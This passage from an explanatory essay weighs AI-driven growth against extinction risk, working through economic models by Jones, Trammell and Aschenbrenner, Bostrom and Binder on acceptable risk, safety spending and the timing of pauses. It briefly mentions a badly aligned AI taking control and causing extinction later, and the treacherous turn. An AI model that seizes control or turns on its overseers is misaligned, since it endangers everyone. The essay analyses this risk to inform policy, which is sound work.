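The likely effect is small, though. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by about 30% in six weeks. If every company delayed by six weeks, the best model would have a time horizon of about 31 hours when it would otherwise have had one of 40 hours. It would reach 40 hours six weeks later, and growth would continue at the old rate. To gain Amodei's additional year, companies would have to repeat such a delay eight or nine times, or take twice as long to make each year's progress.

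The 14-day wait should have even less effect on speed. Suppose a new model would make Anthropic's research 20% faster. During the wait, researchers keep using the previous model, so they lose only the additional 20%, or less than three days' work at the old pace. The wait may still be worthwhile, because it gives people two weeks to find faults in a model before that model helps design its successor. But slowing recursive self-improvement itself would require a much longer wait, and every other leading company would have to follow it too.

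## An economic model of growth against the risk of extinction

Someone can expect AI to be very good for people and still think it has a small chance of killing everyone. Economists often judge whether to take such a risk by its expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose AI has a 95% chance of making the future twice as good and a 5% chance of ending it. The expected value of developing AI is then 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 0 = 1.9 times that of a future without it, which favours going ahead.

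The rule would also favour taking the same bet again and again. After fourteen rounds, humanity would have only a 49% chance of having survived, but the expected value would be about 8,000 times its starting level. Few people would want to go that far, partly because becoming twice as rich does not usually make someone's life twice as good. An economic model can allow for that.

### How long to keep going

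In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of causing extinction in each year that people use it. He shows that people should keep using it until

value of a year of life / a year's consumption = growth rate / yearly risk

American estimates put the value of a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. The left-hand side is therefore about 6, and the right-hand side is 10% / 1% = 10. As people get richer, extra income matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the left-hand side eventually rises to 10.

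How long that takes depends on how fast extra income loses its value. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's welfare, people should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times as rich and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. If the yearly risk were 2%, the right-hand side would be 5, and people should not start at all. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up".

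### The acceptable risk, worked through

Jones's second model has a single gamble. AI either kills everyone at once or raises growth permanently from 2% to 10% a year. The largest risk worth taking is

acceptable risk = 1 − (welfare without AI / welfare with AI)

In Jones's model, γ measures how quickly extra income loses value. When γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare. When it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and when it is 3, a quarter as much.

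Take γ = 2, and let *c* be income as a multiple of today's. Then

welfare in one year = 7 − 1/*c*

Today *c* is 1, so a year of life is worth 6, in line with the American estimates. Being dead is worth 0. Even infinite income would raise a year's value only to 7.

We now add up all future years. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year after allowing for births, and 1% of people die each year, so each year counts about 2% less than the one before. A constant 7 a year is then worth 7 / 0.02 = 350. The part we subtract, 1/*c*, shrinks by a further 2% a year as incomes grow, so it comes to 1 / 0.04 = 25. Welfare without AI is therefore 350 − 25 = 325. With 10% growth, the part we subtract is 1 / 0.12 = 8.3, and welfare is 341.7. The acceptable risk is 1 − 325 / 341.7, or 4.9%.

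People would be risking 325 to gain about 17. If γ were 1, the same steps would give 350 without AI and 550 with it, so the acceptable risk would be 36%. Both calculations use the same growth rates and the same value of life today, and differ only in how much people benefit from extra money. When γ is 2, people as rich as Americans are now already have most of the benefit that money can bring.

Jones reports these results:

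| How fast extra income loses value (γ) | Growth of 10% a year | Growth of 10% and half the death rate | Infinite income at once | Infinite income and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

For γ = 1.5, Jones's formula gives about 10% in the first column. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also find that the results depend heavily on whether welfare has a ceiling. If it does, and nobody can reduce the risk to zero, it may be better not to build such an AI. They also consider cases in which a badly aligned AI takes control but causes extinction only later, whereas in Jones's model the outcome is immediate.

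### Why longer lives change the answer

The second column of results assumes that AI also halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, which would double life expectancy to 200 years. In the worked example, each future year now counts only 1.5% less than the one before. Seven a year is then worth 7 / 0.015 = 467, welfare with AI rises to 458, and the acceptable risk rises to 29%. Halving the death rate without faster growth would justify a risk of about 26%, compared with 4.9% for faster growth alone.

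Extra income only moves people closer to the ceiling of 7, while extra years give them more time near it. In his slides from November 2025, Jones gives the example that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television, but people do need more years to enjoy what they have. Dying of cancer and dying because of AI are the same loss to the person who dies, so a large enough cut in one risk can make up for the other.

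This works only if people need the dangerous AI to get the longer lives. If ordinary medicine or narrower, safer AI systems would halve the death rate anyway, welfare without the gamble would be 438 instead of 325, and the acceptable risk would fall back to about 4%.

Placing more weight on the future can also lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI reduces death rates. When Jones lowers the discount rate in the infinite-income case with γ = 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7% to 3% if death rates stay the same, because there is more future to lose, but rises from 30% to 91% if AI halves them. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed in this calculation, so lower death rates make the population grow faster, and the value of a successful future becomes enormous. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births and no discounting, Jones finds that doubling the length of life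 would justify a risk of up to 50%.

### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones instead asks how much society should pay to make AI safer if companies are going to build it anyway. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual GDP per person. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic to limit a disease that killed about 0.3% of people, though Jones doesn't argue that this was the right amount.

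In his main example, a 1% risk of extinction arrives after ten years. Spending can cut this risk by at most half, and spending a full year's GDP would cut it by a quarter. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. This counts only the interests of people now alive. If they also cared about a future population as large as the present one, the best policy would be to spend 29.5% a year.

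Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran ten million simulations with different ones. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, and it was at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations. But in a third of them it was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it.

One per cent of American GDP is about $290 billion a year, well under half of what four technology companies planned to invest in 2026. The least certain input is how much safety the money would buy, which nobody has measured. There may also not be enough good projects or researchers to use that much money well. Still, the calculation shows that people don't need to think disaster is likely, or care about distant generations, to favour spending a lot on preventing it.

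### Can faster growth make people safer?

Jones compares AI with a future that is otherwise safe. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) that technological stagnation can be dangerous too. A world with nuclear weapons runs some risk every year even if nobody invents anything new. They call this state risk because it comes from the existing state of technology.

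Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage of development in which the chance of extinction is 0.1% a year. If the stage lasts 100 years, the total risk is about 9.5%. If technology advances twice as fast and the stage lasts 50 years, the total is about 4.9%.

Growth also makes people richer, and richer people will give up more consumption for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore expect the yearly risk to rise while people are inventing dangerous technologies and are too poor to pay much for protection, then to fall as they grow richer. They call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who suggested that inequality rises and then falls as a country develops. Faster growth would make the safer period come sooner.

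The argument holds only if the yearly risk eventually falls towards zero fast enough that its sum over all years stays finite. Otherwise a catastrophe is certain eventually. A temporary burst of growth can't change that, but permanently faster growth sometimes can, by making the yearly risk fall fast enough. In the main model, the risk falls fast enough only when γ is above 1 and governments strike roughly the right balance between consumption and safety. The speed-up also has to be general, because advancing dangerous technologies without the protective ones could make things worse.

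The danger must also come mainly from having technologies, not from developing them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the danger of developing them transition risk. Suppose that doubling the pace of development multiplies the yearly risk by 2ᵏ. It also halves the number of years needed to reach a given level of technology, so

total risk after doubling the pace = old total × 2ᵏ⁻¹

This is an approximation for small risks. If *k* is 0, the risk is pure state risk and the total halves. If *k* is 1, each invention is equally dangerous however fast people reach it, so speed doesn't change the total. If *k* is 2, perhaps because people in a hurry skip their checks, the total doubles. Better safety policy can offset some of this increase, but if transition risk were the only risk, the safest course would be to stop inventing.

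Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude in a revised version of their paper that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high. They add, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that faster growth increases transition risk when risk rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments, so there may be a limit to the safest growth rate.

Superintelligence, as Yudkowsky and Soares describe it, is mostly a transition risk, because the danger comes from building it. Even a small transition risk can cancel the benefit of speed, as an example in the 2024 paper shows. In it, the yearly risk is 0.1% today and peaks in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving in the long run. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. If the jump came from an AI that had more than about a 1.1% chance of causing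 extinction, people would be safer without it.

The argument also doesn't support leaving AI unregulated. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that growth reduces risk in their model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner. They mention Andreessen's manifesto as an example of a view their paper does not justify.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom, who warned in 2014 about the treacherous turn, argues for accepting large risks in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a patient with a fatal heart condition, rather than to Russian roulette, as people often do. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die if nothing changes.

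He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep their risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only options are to launch it now or never, launching gives people more years on average as long as

(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

That is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

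Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while researchers make the system safer. Suppose the risk is 20% and safety work reduces it by a tenth each year. A year's delay removes about 2 percentage points of risk. But about 2.5% of people die during that year, and each of them loses an 80% chance of a very long life, which is also a loss of about 2 points. The gain and loss nearly balance, and Bostrom's formula gives a delay of about eight months. If the initial risk were 50%, the delay would be about nine years.

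He adds many refinements, including impatience, better quality of life and safety tests, but the best delay is still short in most cases. Long delays make sense only if the risk starts very high and safety work makes steady but fairly slow progress. He also thinks a pause is most useful once developers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent and can study it directly. His recommendation, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to move quickly to that point and then perhaps pause for months or a few years.

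In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as a case for rushing and calls that position abhorrent. Bostrom favours speed in the early stages but says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### Who counts

Bostrom's figures depend on counting only people already alive. A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risk, complained that most readers would not realise how much this assumption matters. A reply said that voters and governments usually count even fewer people, since they care little about foreigners, let alone people born thousands of years from now. That is probably how governments behave, but it doesn't justify leaving those people out.

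In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the danger of launching superintelligence against the danger that something else destroys humanity first. If only humanity's survival matters, waiting is worthwhile as long as each year of safety work adds more to the chance of survival than the other dangers take away. If the risk from AI is again 20%, falling by a tenth each year, and the other dangers add up to 0.1% a year, this change in whose future counts lengthens the best delay from eight months to about 29 years. The risk at launch is then about 1%.

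Jones's 2023 model lies between these two. It includes people not yet born, but discounts their welfare. It also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, since each person has the same chance of dying either way. Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree, because humanity could recover from losing a tenth of its population. Anyone who disagrees for that reason should accept less risk than his table allows.

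People alive today also have different interests. Poor people gain more from extra income, and people who are old or seriously ill have less to lose by taking the risk and less time to wait. A healthy, well-paid 30-year-old has good reason to be more cautious.

### Turning down a bet that will probably pay off

All these calculations require a probability of disaster that must come from elsewhere. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. With γ = 2, either risk is too high if AI only speeds up growth, but acceptable if it also halves death rates. Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is almost certain, which would put the risk far above Jones's limits for γ = 2.

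The probability can also change. Jones notes that his model leaves out safety work and the option of waiting. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added the possibility that a pause could make AI safer. After correcting an error in the code in 2025, Houlden found cases where pausing was the best choice.

An optimist might think AI has a 90% chance of going very well and a 10% chance of killing everyone. If AI would only speed up growth, expected welfare in the worked example is 0.9 × 341.7 = 308 with AI and 325 without it, so the optimist should not build it. If AI would also halve death rates, expected welfare with AI is 0.9 × 458 = 412, so building it now is much better than never building it.

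But suppose that waiting a year would lower the risk from 10% to 8%. Waiting is then worth 419, including the ordinary year in between. The optimist should therefore wait, even though the gamble would probably succeed today and is better than giving up AI for ever. In this example, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about half a percentage point, to below 9.5%. Amodei hopes that one or two more years would reduce the danger greatly, but a much smaller reduction would be enough here.

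The year must make AI safer, though. If one company waits and a less careful one does not, the risk may stay the same or rise. Bostrom lists other ways a pause could go wrong. Work could move into secret military projects, people could waste the time on paperwork, or a temporary ban could become permanent. An optimist who wants to wait therefore needs a plan for using the time and some way to get other developers to wait too.
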